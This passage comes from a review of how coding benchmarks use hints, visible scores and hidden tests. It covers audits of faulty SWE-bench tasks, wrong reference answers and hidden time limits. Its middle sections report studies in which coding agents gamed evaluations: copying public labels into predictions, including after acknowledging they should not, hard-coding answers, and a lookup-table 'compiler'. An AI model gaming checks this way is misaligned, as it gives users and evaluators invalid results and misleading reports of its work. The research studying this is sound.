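The scores also don't show how well a model would do with help from real people. Miao and colleagues collected human feedback on 50 failed programs and found that it helped GPT-5 less than o4-mini's hints did. The annotators tended to point out surface problems without explaining the cause. In a small evaluation by Han and colleagues, two raters found 55% of the simulated expert's messages helpful, compared with 35% of messages from real ChatGPT users. An informed critic resembles an unusually careful reviewer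 with a finished solution more than it does a typical user.

To interpret a score with hints, a reader needs the critic's name and version, its prompt, everything it could see, and the hints themselves. The reader also needs scores from several conditions with the same number of attempts:

| Condition | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No hints | The effect of extra attempts |
| Hints from the same critic without private data | The critic's own skill |
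| Hints from the informed critic | The added value of access to the answer |
| Reference solution in the prompt | How well the model can use an answer it has been given |

None of these four benchmarks reports the full set of conditions. PAIR-Bench reports the first for two models, but not the second or the last. *ConvCodeWorld* and *RECODE-H* include versions of the last, and *When Benchmarks Talk* replaces the uninformed critic with self-criticism.

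Recorded hints can remove some of the variation between runs. Han and colleagues offer a version of their benchmark that replays the failed programs of one weak model, CodeLlama 7B, together with the hints it received. Every model then gets the same text, and the rankings correlate well with those from live hints (0.82 to 0.99). But the models are repairing CodeLlama's mistakes instead of their own, and if a recorded hint gives away an answer, every model sees it.

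Reporting how strong a hint each repair needed is also useful, because the final repair rate doesn't show it. Le and colleagues award six points for fixing a group of failures with a level 1 hint, one point at level 6 and none for a group that stays broken. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini needed slightly less help than Qwen3 Coder 30B, averaging 3.80 points against 3.61, although Qwen repaired more programs in the end, 90.9% against 85.5%.

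## What agents do when scores or test cases are visible

A critic controls what goes into its hint. A coding agent, which is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps, can also gather information itself. It can read any evaluation data in its working folder, and if it can run the evaluator, it can try a hundred programs and keep the one with the best score. Several research groups have let agents improve programs using visible results, then tested the finished programs on data the agents never saw.

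A program may score much higher on the visible data than on hidden tests because the agent took a shortcut, such as copying stored answers into the output. Ordinary overfitting can cause the same gap. In that case, each change is a reasonable attempt at the task, but the agent keeps whatever raises the visible score, including changes that help only on the visible cases. Someone has to read the code to tell shortcuts from overfitting. A gap can also appear without either if the hidden tests are harder or cover more of the task.

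### A user who keeps asking for more

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied a common way of working with agents, in which the user watches a score and little else. In their first experiment, the agent wrote a Python script to predict people's income bracket from census data. The agent had 600 training examples and 200 public examples, all with the correct labels, and the prompt mentioned that the public file included labels. The agent could not see the 200 private examples.

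In each round, the test software ran the script and compared its predictions with the public labels. A simulated user then reported the accuracy, mentioned a target of 95% and asked for a better result. If the script crashed, the user sent the error message instead. The exchange lasted up to ten rounds and ended early if public accuracy reached 100%. The instructions did not forbid using the public labels.

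GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had five runs each. In all ten runs, the agent used the public labels as a shortcut and reached 100% on the public examples, while private accuracy averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 first took the shortcut in round 1.4 on average. Claude usually made some ordinary attempts first and took it in round 3.6 on average.

The main experiment used 34 tasks from Kaggle competitions, covering tables, text and images. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. They could inspect and edit a project folder that again contained the public labels, and the user reported the public score after every round.

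Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (30%) included at least one shortcut, and shortcuts occurred in every task. The paper's conclusion gives the count as 462, but 403 fits the rates the paper reports for each model family. GPT models took a shortcut in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%, while the Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely did. The GPT models mostly copied the labels into their predictions. The Claude models more often added the public examples to their training data, which is less direct but still invalidates the public score.

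These counts depend on GPT-5.4's reading of the code. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 197 of 214 checks, and 15 of its 17 errors were missed shortcuts, so the true shortcut rate may be slightly higher.

Agents that did better on the private data also took more shortcuts, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. A benchmark that ranks agents by a visible score could therefore be least reliable for the strongest ones. For example, in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compares repeated runs of coding agents on a single machine-learning task, the top-ranked programs broke the rules. They either learned from the labels in the evaluation file or built features from the evaluation examples.

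A good private score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. On a task that rewrites Russian text as it would be spoken, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public labels and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.97 on the private data. When the prompt forbade copying, it scored 0.97 on both. On a character-recognition task, Claude Opus 4.6 also copied the public labels and scored 1.00 on the public data, but it scored 0.00 on the private data. How much copying lowers the private score depends on what the program does when there are no labels to copy.

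### Pressure and instructions

Chen and colleagues varied the user's tone on three of the tasks with four agents, giving 12 runs per tone. The last column below is a ranking score from 0 to 1 based on private results, where higher is better.

| User's tone | Example | Runs with a shortcut by round 5 | Average round of first shortcut | Private performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
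| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High (the default) | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Very high | Insults and swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

Across the first three rows, agents took shortcuts earlier and had worse private results as the user became more demanding. When the user swore, the shortcuts came somewhat later than in the third row, but private results were no better. Each row covers 12 runs, so the difference between low and high pressure is more reliable than the exact order of the other rows.

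Instructions had a larger effect. With the default prompt, all 12 runs included a shortcut. When the prompt asked agents to treat the public labels as part of a held-out test, 9 did. When it banned using the labels for training, tuning or prediction, only 1 did. Under the held-out test prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that it should not train on the labels and then copied them into its submission.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *BAITBENCH*. They gave seven agents three synthetic prediction tasks and let them run the evaluator as often as they liked within a time limit. In one task, the same individuals appeared in both the training and public data, so a program could look up a person's typical value instead of predicting it from the measurements. That shortcut fails on hidden data about new people.

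Two language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as "reward hacking", meaning the agent raised its public score with a method that fails on the hidden data. A rule in the prompt warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping individuals lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

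A ban on using one column of one file is easier to follow than Prasad and colleagues' rule, which requires the agent to give up a technique that works well for raising its score. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in most of the runs where both judges found reward hacking, so failure to notice it is not the main explanation. But it is debatable whether some of the runs without the rule count as reward hacking, because the basic prompt did not mention validity and a company forecasting sales to existing customers would want a program to use each customer's history.

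### Separating the score from the labels

The agents in *Chasing the Public Score* had both a reported score and readable labels in every condition, so the experiments cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two, although some of the results help.

GPT-5.4's average of 1.4 rounds over five runs means that at least three runs used the labels in the first round, before the user had reported any score. Readable labels and a request for accurate predictions were often enough for that model to use the labels. The labels also explain the perfect scores. An accuracy of 81% on 200 examples leaves about 38 mistakes, which could be spread among the examples in roughly 10⁴¹ ways. Before its tenth script, an agent has received at most nine scores, and by the counting argument from the theory of repeated answers, these can distinguish only about 5 × 10²⁰ cases. The scores alone could therefore hardly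 have taken all ten runs to 100%.

The tone of the user's messages still changed how soon agents took the shortcut, though the labels stayed equally easy to read. But the user reported the score in every version, so this comparison measures the effect of pressure, not the effect of reporting the score.

One *BAITBENCH* task shows that reading labels doesn't always lead to a misleading program. Its labels were unpredictable coin flips. The instructions allowed agents to use the public labels only through the evaluator, but many agents read them directly to compare candidate programs. The judges classified only 16.3% of these runs as reward hacking, because they looked at whether the final program incorporated the leaked information and had an advantage that vanished on the hidden data. Counting every run that broke the rule would have given a higher figure.

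The missing experiment would hide the labels from agents but still report the score. Agents could not copy the labels, but they could still overfit by trying many programs.

### Overfitting to a score

Evolutionary coding agents come close to that arrangement. A language model repeatedly modifies earlier programs, an evaluator scores the results, and a search procedure chooses which programs to develop further. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined four such systems on ten problems from ALE-Bench in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* The problems come from contests run by the Japanese site AtCoder, where programs compete for the best score on tasks too hard to solve exactly.

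Each search ran for 100 iterations against public scores. Pelleriti and colleagues then used AtCoder's private tests to rescore the programs that had set new public records. The table compares each run's starting program with its best program by public score.

| System | Runs rescored | Private score rose | Private score fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
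| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 9 | 12 |

When the public score improved, the private rating was therefore as likely to fall as to rise. Six of the nine drops were at most 200 points on AtCoder's rating scale, but the other three were much larger. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although the public score had improved in both runs.

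This looks like ordinary overfitting, which can happen without copying any answers. The most common edit across the searches changed numerical settings, and settings that work on the public cases may not work on others. Choosing the best of about a hundred programs also favours those that happened to do well on the public cases.

*AIRA_2* (2026) argues that luck is a larger problem than overfitting, at least for agents that do machine-learning research. Earlier work had found that such agents did worse on the final test when they searched for longer, and attributed this to overfitting. The agents there reported their own evaluation results, so a lucky data split could look like progress and misdirect the search. When agents were scored by one consistent evaluation that they could not see, their results kept improving with longer searches. Choosing the final program using data from the search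 also worked about as well as choosing it using unseen data, which memorisation would not easily explain. The paper adds that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing time.

### A failure report that printed the answers

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, encountered memorisation by accident and then redesigned their experiment. They needed a program for an app that helps people learn the Quran by heart. Given a speech recogniser's transcript, the program had to identify which verses someone had recited and divide the transcript among them, or report that the recording was not a recitation.

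Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 had three runs each. The agent edited a solution file, ran the evaluator and kept each change that improved the score, for up to 30 experiments or one hour. The score was a sum of errors, so lower was better. An empty program scored 2.0.

The first study used the same 258 recordings for feedback and for the final score. When a program got the verses wrong, the failure report printed the correct verse numbers. All six runs reached the same general method. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with errors of 0.062 to 0.088. Codex had errors of 0.026 to 0.044 at the 13th experiment, but continued and finished at 0.005 to 0.010.

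Part of that later progress came from special cases for individual recordings. Codex's final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. A few such numbers can be legitimate, but one program mapped a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. Two of Codex's scores were better than the stored answers would have received, because two recordings had inconsistent labels. The instructions did not forbid special cases, so these shortcuts broke no rules.

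For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes. They reserved 107 recordings for a final test and left the agents with 151. They removed the correct verse numbers from the failure report. They told both agents about the reserved recordings and warned them that memorised answers would not carry over. They also started each run in a fresh copy of the project with no shared history, because one Codex run had found another agent's unfinished solution through the version-control system. They discarded that run and repeated it.

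| Error (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.062–0.088 | 0.005–0.010 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.044–0.098 | 0.008–0.045 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.080–0.153 | 0.079–0.588 |
| The same, ignoring the non-recitation check | 0.080–0.153 | 0.079–0.088 |

Codex's programs no longer contained hard-coded verse numbers, and its large lead disappeared when the researchers scored the programs on the held-out recordings. Codex's worst result, 0.588, comes almost entirely from one mistake. Only two of the held-out recordings were not recitations, so misclassifying one of them added 0.5 to the score. Without that component, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude 0.121, so Codex, which had memorised answers in the first study, wrote the more accurate programs in the second.

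Overfitting continued in a milder form. Two Codex programs had no hard-coded verse numbers, but their errors were about ten times higher on the held-out recordings (0.08 to 0.09) than on the visible ones (about 0.008). The extra tuning seems to have been wasted effort but not harmful, since one of those programs narrowly beat all three of Claude's on the held-out recordings and the other beat two of them.

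The design can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorisation. The paper's discussion acknowledges this, but its conclusion credits the paragraph that told agents about the held-out recordings. Removing the answers from the report may have mattered less than it seems, because the agents still ran the evaluator on the 151 visible recordings in their own workspace, so the correct answers were probably still in a file there. The first study also had no held-out recordings, so its results don't show how much the hard-coding would have hurt performance on new ones.

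The loop still produced a useful program. The best one had a held-out error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it replaced. One non-recitation recording again accounted for 0.5 of the older software's error, so about 0.26 is a fairer comparison. The researchers also used the held-out results to pick the best program, which makes its error look slightly lower than it should.

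### Two examples and a long specification

Visible test cases can mislead an agent even when it copies nothing, because a few examples cover only part of a large task. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, as a customer might, to build or improve other agents. In ten tasks the coding agent started from an empty folder, in ten it had to add features to existing products such as Claude Code, and in five it had to raise a working agent's score on a known benchmark.

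For the first two groups, the builder saw the written requirements and two example cases. It could submit repeatedly, within limits on time and number of submissions, and received scores and summarised feedback on those two cases each time. Six held-out cases then tested the final version, including on requirements that the examples left out.

One extension to Claude Code, written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 100 on the visible cases but 28.3 on the held-out ones. Eleven of the agents built from scratch also scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones.

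Deliberate copying explains little of that gap. Only one of the eleven hard-coded its two examples. Across all the agents built from scratch, 58% of the held-out runs failed basic validity checks, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. Many of these programs had not been made to work beyond the examples. The held-out cases were also meant to cover requirements that the visible cases did not, so part of the gap reflects unfinished work rather than fitting to the visible cases.

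The five benchmark tasks give a cleaner comparison, because their visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The protocol picked each run's best version by its visible score, and these versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. That selection explains some of the difference, but in 14 of the 25 runs the code was also fitted to specific cases. On one benchmark, two builders wrote rules that used keywords to recognise the visible types of task. Their programs gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost about 15 points each on the held-out ones.

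The examples are still worth showing. Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples on two tasks, with three builds per condition. For translating scientific PDFs, the average held-out score was 0.0 with no examples, 34.3 with two and 33.2 with four. For converting documents to slides, the averages were 4.2, 33.5 and 15.2. With so few builds, the drop to 15.2 could be chance, but the gain from the first two examples is large on both tasks.

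*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, while a hidden test would use both in one query. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap grew with the size of the program, and longer searches did not reliably close it.

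*SpecBench* counts any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored results for the visible test inputs. Other programs implemented each feature without cheating, but the features didn't work together. This distinction may explain why weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, while stronger models took more shortcuts in *Chasing the Public Score*. Weak models often lack the skill to connect the parts of a large program. Copying a column of labels, as in *Chasing the Public Score*, takes very little skill, so models differ in how readily they do it.

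### Visible tests of earlier work

Visible tests can also help without distorting a comparison. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on real Python projects. One experiment compared how well an agent handled the next request when human developers had written the existing code and when an agent had written it. All the existing code had passed its tests.

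The comparison between human-written and agent-written code was run twice, once with the developers' tests for earlier requests in the project folder and once without them. Tests for the current request stayed hidden both times. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models with clean data in both versions, the visible tests raised the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points on both kinds of code. The difference between the two kinds of code changed by −0.4 to +1.5 points across four models, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

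Cuadron and Gupta think the tests helped by showing the agent when a change broke something that used to work, and by revealing names and conventions that later tests relied on. Revealing these is a form of leakage, but both sides of the comparison received it equally. An agent also had little to gain from memorising the old tests, since the new request had tests of its own. By contrast, the hard-coded verse numbers in the Quran study counted directly towards the score.

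The effects may differ between the two sides of a comparison. In Yen and colleagues' work, seeing failed tests helped some models far more than others and changed their ranking. The *BOBA* result covers one comparison, in which the same model worked on two versions of the code.

On the same benchmark, frontier models also did better when told only that they had failed. Without feedback, ten agents completed an average of 51% of the chains. The average rose to 59% when they received a bare "verification failed" message after each failed request and had one chance to repair it. Restarting from the same faulty code without the message did not help, so the extra try alone does not explain the gain. With the repairs, however, the share of chains in which an earlier test broke along the way rose by 3 to 9 points.

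Repeating the bare message raised the share of failures that GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired from about 30% after one round to between 54% and 59% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. Telling the agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message.

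## When the hidden criteria are unfair or wrong

The case for hiding tests assumes the tests are right. A model can't meet a requirement nobody told it about, and when an evaluator returns only "failed", the evaluator's mistakes look the same as the model's. The table shows three such mistakes, each added separately to `busiest_hour`.

| Fault | In `busiest_hour` | Effect of showing the failed test |
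|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The prompt doesn't mention ties, but a test expects the earliest hour | The model learns the rule and can write a program that is right for every list |
| Over-strict test | A test imports a helper called `count_hours`, which the prompt never names | The model adds a function with that name, and the program works no better than before |
| Wrong reference | The prompt asks for the earliest hour, but the reference program returns the latest | The model has to break a correct program to pass |

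Showing the failed test can turn all three failures into passes, but only the missing requirement leads to a better program.

### The tasks that one model kept failing

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of the benchmark, whose hidden tests come from the changes that originally fixed each bug. In 2024, three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

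They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details ("narrow" tests). In 18.8%, they checked functions not requested in the description ("wide" tests), and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One task with a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It asks for type hints to appear in diagrams, but the tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description doesn't mention. A working program without that function fails with an import error. As with `any_account_below_zero`, feedback would reveal the missing name, and the benchmark would count adding it as a repair.

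One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has tests that are too wide. The original change fixed three problems in one function, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) rightly warns against applying the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. Faulty tests make tasks hard to pass, so a sample of hard tasks will contain a higher proportion of them. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

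OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning included information about it from the release notes of Django, a web framework. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description.

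Contamination matters more when the task description omits a requirement. A model that remembers the original fix knows what will pass the tests, while an equally good programmer without that memory has to guess. The score then partly measures exposure to the answers, and OpenAI has stopped reporting it.

### How common over-strict tests are

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for over-strict tests across all 500 tasks. Two language models read each description and its tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as over-strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, most of them clear cases, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

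It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). The 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. In one flagged task, very large numbers crash Django's date selector, and the test requires the selector to return the exact text "0-0-0" instead. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

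Flagged tasks could simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests' unstated requirements and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix. 61% of them passed. As a control, they required the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the control passes came from five tasks, and in four of those the inspected patches missed a related case. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too and passed only because the tests were weaker. Counting them all as correct would add at most 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions.

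OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks, as the replacement. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers had found 34.1% broken. The faults included overly strict tests, tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. The Decoder reports that in one Open Library task, the description asked for one space but the hidden test required two.

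Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the same tasks for over-strict tests alone. These judges never saw the project's code, which might have settled some details the description left open. OpenAI's agents could read the code, which may explain part of the difference.

Smaller benchmarks have the same problem. Siddeeq and colleagues audited 138 of their own candidate tasks and found 28 whose tests required unstated behaviour. After they repaired the descriptions, references and tests, 170 of 1,890 verdicts changed, or about one in eleven. Of these, 87 went from fail to pass and 83 from pass to fail, so the overall pass rate barely moved and would not have revealed the changes.

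### Repairing the task instead of the feedback

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89. Together these make up 66% of the tasks, far above OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but they include many repairs to the software around the tests, such as scripts that ran a project's whole test suite when only a few tests counted.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
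|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty test software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first four rows add up to 212 tasks, or 29%, which is close to OpenAI's figure.

Aggarwal and Hu had loosened tests to fit the description. Dan and colleagues left the tests alone and changed the instructions. Their rule was that if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference solution adds, the instructions must state that behaviour without revealing how the reference implements it. A loosened test can accept wrong programs, and fuller instructions can give away the solution.

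In one repaired task, a program lists the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, models used the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. No model configuration had solved the task. Once the instructions said to remove the extension, all five systems in the comparison solved it. Dan and colleagues report similar results for 27 repaired instructions. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Some of the later systems used newer models, so the new instructions may not explain every success.

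Dan and colleagues checked a repair by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference, write a solution from the new instructions alone. They accepted the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A multi-attempt benchmark could use the same check before release. If a competent person can't pass the hidden tests using only the task description, some of what the benchmark records as repair will be models discovering requirements the description should have included.

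### When the reference is wrong

Most of these audits concern tests that demand too much. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found errors in the reference answers instead. It collected 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics and compared each agent's numerical answer with the expert's.

GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems it had solved. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's, which left it with 49 correct answers out of 50. A separate check showed that two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the grading key now accepts each convention the agents used.

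These were single answers without feedback. In a repair loop, a wrong reference does further damage, because an agent with the right answer gets a failure result and starts looking for a mistake that isn't there. Reporting the measured error would be worse than reporting only "failed", since it would lead the agent step by step towards the wrong value. A mild form of this occurred in *PDE-SHARP*, where advection solvers scored better by imitating the errors in their reference data.

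Strong models also make a wrong reference easier to find, because their failures are more likely to be caused by the evaluator. But a review that starts from failures will miss any case where an agent makes the same mistake as the expert. Checking a sample of passes would help find these cases, and Siddeeq and colleagues' 83 lost passes suggest this is worth doing.

Evaluators can check some references before any model runs. For the 109 equations without a known solution, *PDEAgent-Bench* computes solutions at three levels of refinement and keeps the task only if the second refinement changes the answer less than the first. In the retained tasks, the second change was at most 0.86%, and never more than 0.45 times the first. If later changes kept shrinking at least that fast, the finest solution would be within about 0.7% of the value it is approaching. This check catches a mesh that is too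 coarse, but not a sign error in the equation, because the solver would converge just as well to the wrong answer.

### A time limit the model can't see

A reasonable threshold can still cause unfair failures if the evaluator hides it from the model. Suppose a program solves an equation on an N × N mesh, with runtime proportional to N² and error proportional to 1/N³. The evaluator allows 9 seconds and a relative error of 4 × 10⁻⁴, but reports to the model only which check the program failed.

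| Attempt | N | Runtime | Error | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 12 s | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Too slow |
| 2 | 60 | 3 s | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | Not accurate enough |
| 3 | 90 | 6.75 s | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | Not accurate enough |

The model sensibly halves N to save time, then tries the midpoint. But only values from 96 to 103 pass both checks, and the final program is less than half as accurate as the first. If a user had needed accuracy more than those three seconds, the feedback would have made the program worse.

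Besides coarsening the mesh, a model can save time by changing the method. Dong and colleagues compared two methods for tracking a rotating shape. A simple method on a 384 × 384 mesh took 34.4 seconds with an error of 0.85, while a more sophisticated one on a 48 × 48 mesh took 1.36 seconds with an error of 0.78. Knowing the time limit would not have revealed the better method, but a model that knows its code is 25 times too slow has a reason to look for one.

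### Four ways to handle the limit

The second attempt would probably have passed if the evaluator had published the threshold. With a 9-second limit and its own runtime of 12 seconds, the model can calculate that N = 103 should take 8.8 seconds, and the error there is 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. The model can't learn anything about the solution from the limit alone. If the evaluator also publishes the rule used to set it, the model can work out the baseline's runtime, but not its mesh or method.

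In the trace that Dong and colleagues published, the agent did much better than it needed to pass. It knew that it was allowed an error of 5.44 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.48 seconds, and its solver had an error about 900 times smaller than the limit and took 1.05 seconds. This is only one case, but the usual worry is that a model will do the least that passes.

**Publishing only the rule**, as *PDEAgent-Bench* does, lets everyone know that a program may take up to three times as long as the baseline. Outsiders can judge whether that is fair and test other multipliers. The model still isn't given the time limit for its own task and can only infer bounds on it from failures.

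**Reporting a coarse distance** is a compromise. The evaluator could say whether a program exceeded the limit by a factor of less than 1.5, between 1.5 and 3, or more than 3. Here the model would receive "less than 1.5" and could infer that the limit was between 8 and 12 seconds. Aiming for 8 seconds gives N = 97, which passes both checks. With three bands for accuracy, three for runtime, and a message for crashes, the evaluator has seven possible messages. For three attempts and 100 hidden tests, the earlier counting argument gives a margin of 0.197, compared with 0.177 for plain stage labels and 0.331 for three-digit errors. Neither *PDEAgent-Bench* nor Dong and colleagues tested this option, so only arithmetic supports it.

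The bands would be most useful for programs that miss the time limit by a wide margin. On *PDEAgent-Bench*, the choice of runtime multiplier had little effect on pass rates, which suggests that few programs are close to the limit. Moving the threshold would change few verdicts there, but how to revise a slow program depends on whether it needs to be twice as fast or twenty times as fast.

**Keeping the limit hidden and reviewing disputed failures by hand** reveals nothing to the model and doesn't help it choose a mesh. It is the only one of the four options that can correct a wrong reference or an unreasonable limit. It also takes a lot of time. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. Reviewers need a rule for changing a verdict before they see which model would benefit, and a corrected criterion has to apply to every model's programs.

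| Method | What the model learns | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the threshold | The exact limit | Guesswork about how much to change |
| Publish the rule | How strict limits are in general | Outsiders' inability to check the limits |
| Report a coarse distance | A range for the limit | Most of the guesswork |
| Review disputed failures | Nothing during the run | Wrong references, over-strict tests and unreasonable limits |

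An evaluator can both publish the threshold and review the expected answer. Review is still needed when the model knows how close its output must be to the expected answer, because that answer may be wrong.

### Requirements and test contents

If a user needs an answer within 9 seconds, that limit is part of the task and belongs in the first prompt, along with the tie rule. If a requirement is revealed only after a failure, every model loses an attempt, and a single-attempt score counts that failure even if the model succeeds on the next try.

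Hiding a test's contents, unlike hiding its criteria, can be fair. An evaluator that has stated the tie rule can withhold the list `["14:05", "09:30"]` and its expected answer.

The boundary between a necessary requirement and a leaked solution is harder to see in a large project. One of the instructions that Dan and colleagues repaired had told the agent which block of error-handling code to change. The new version specifies which error the application must raise and leaves the agent to find the code. Engineers rejected all the reported faults on 45 tasks, and 26 of the rejected reports were claims that the instructions leaked the solution, so even careful reviewers often mistake a requirement for a leak.

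Some tests check only incidental details of how the reference solution is written. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks with such tests, because stating those details would give away the solution and omitting them would cause correct programs to fail.
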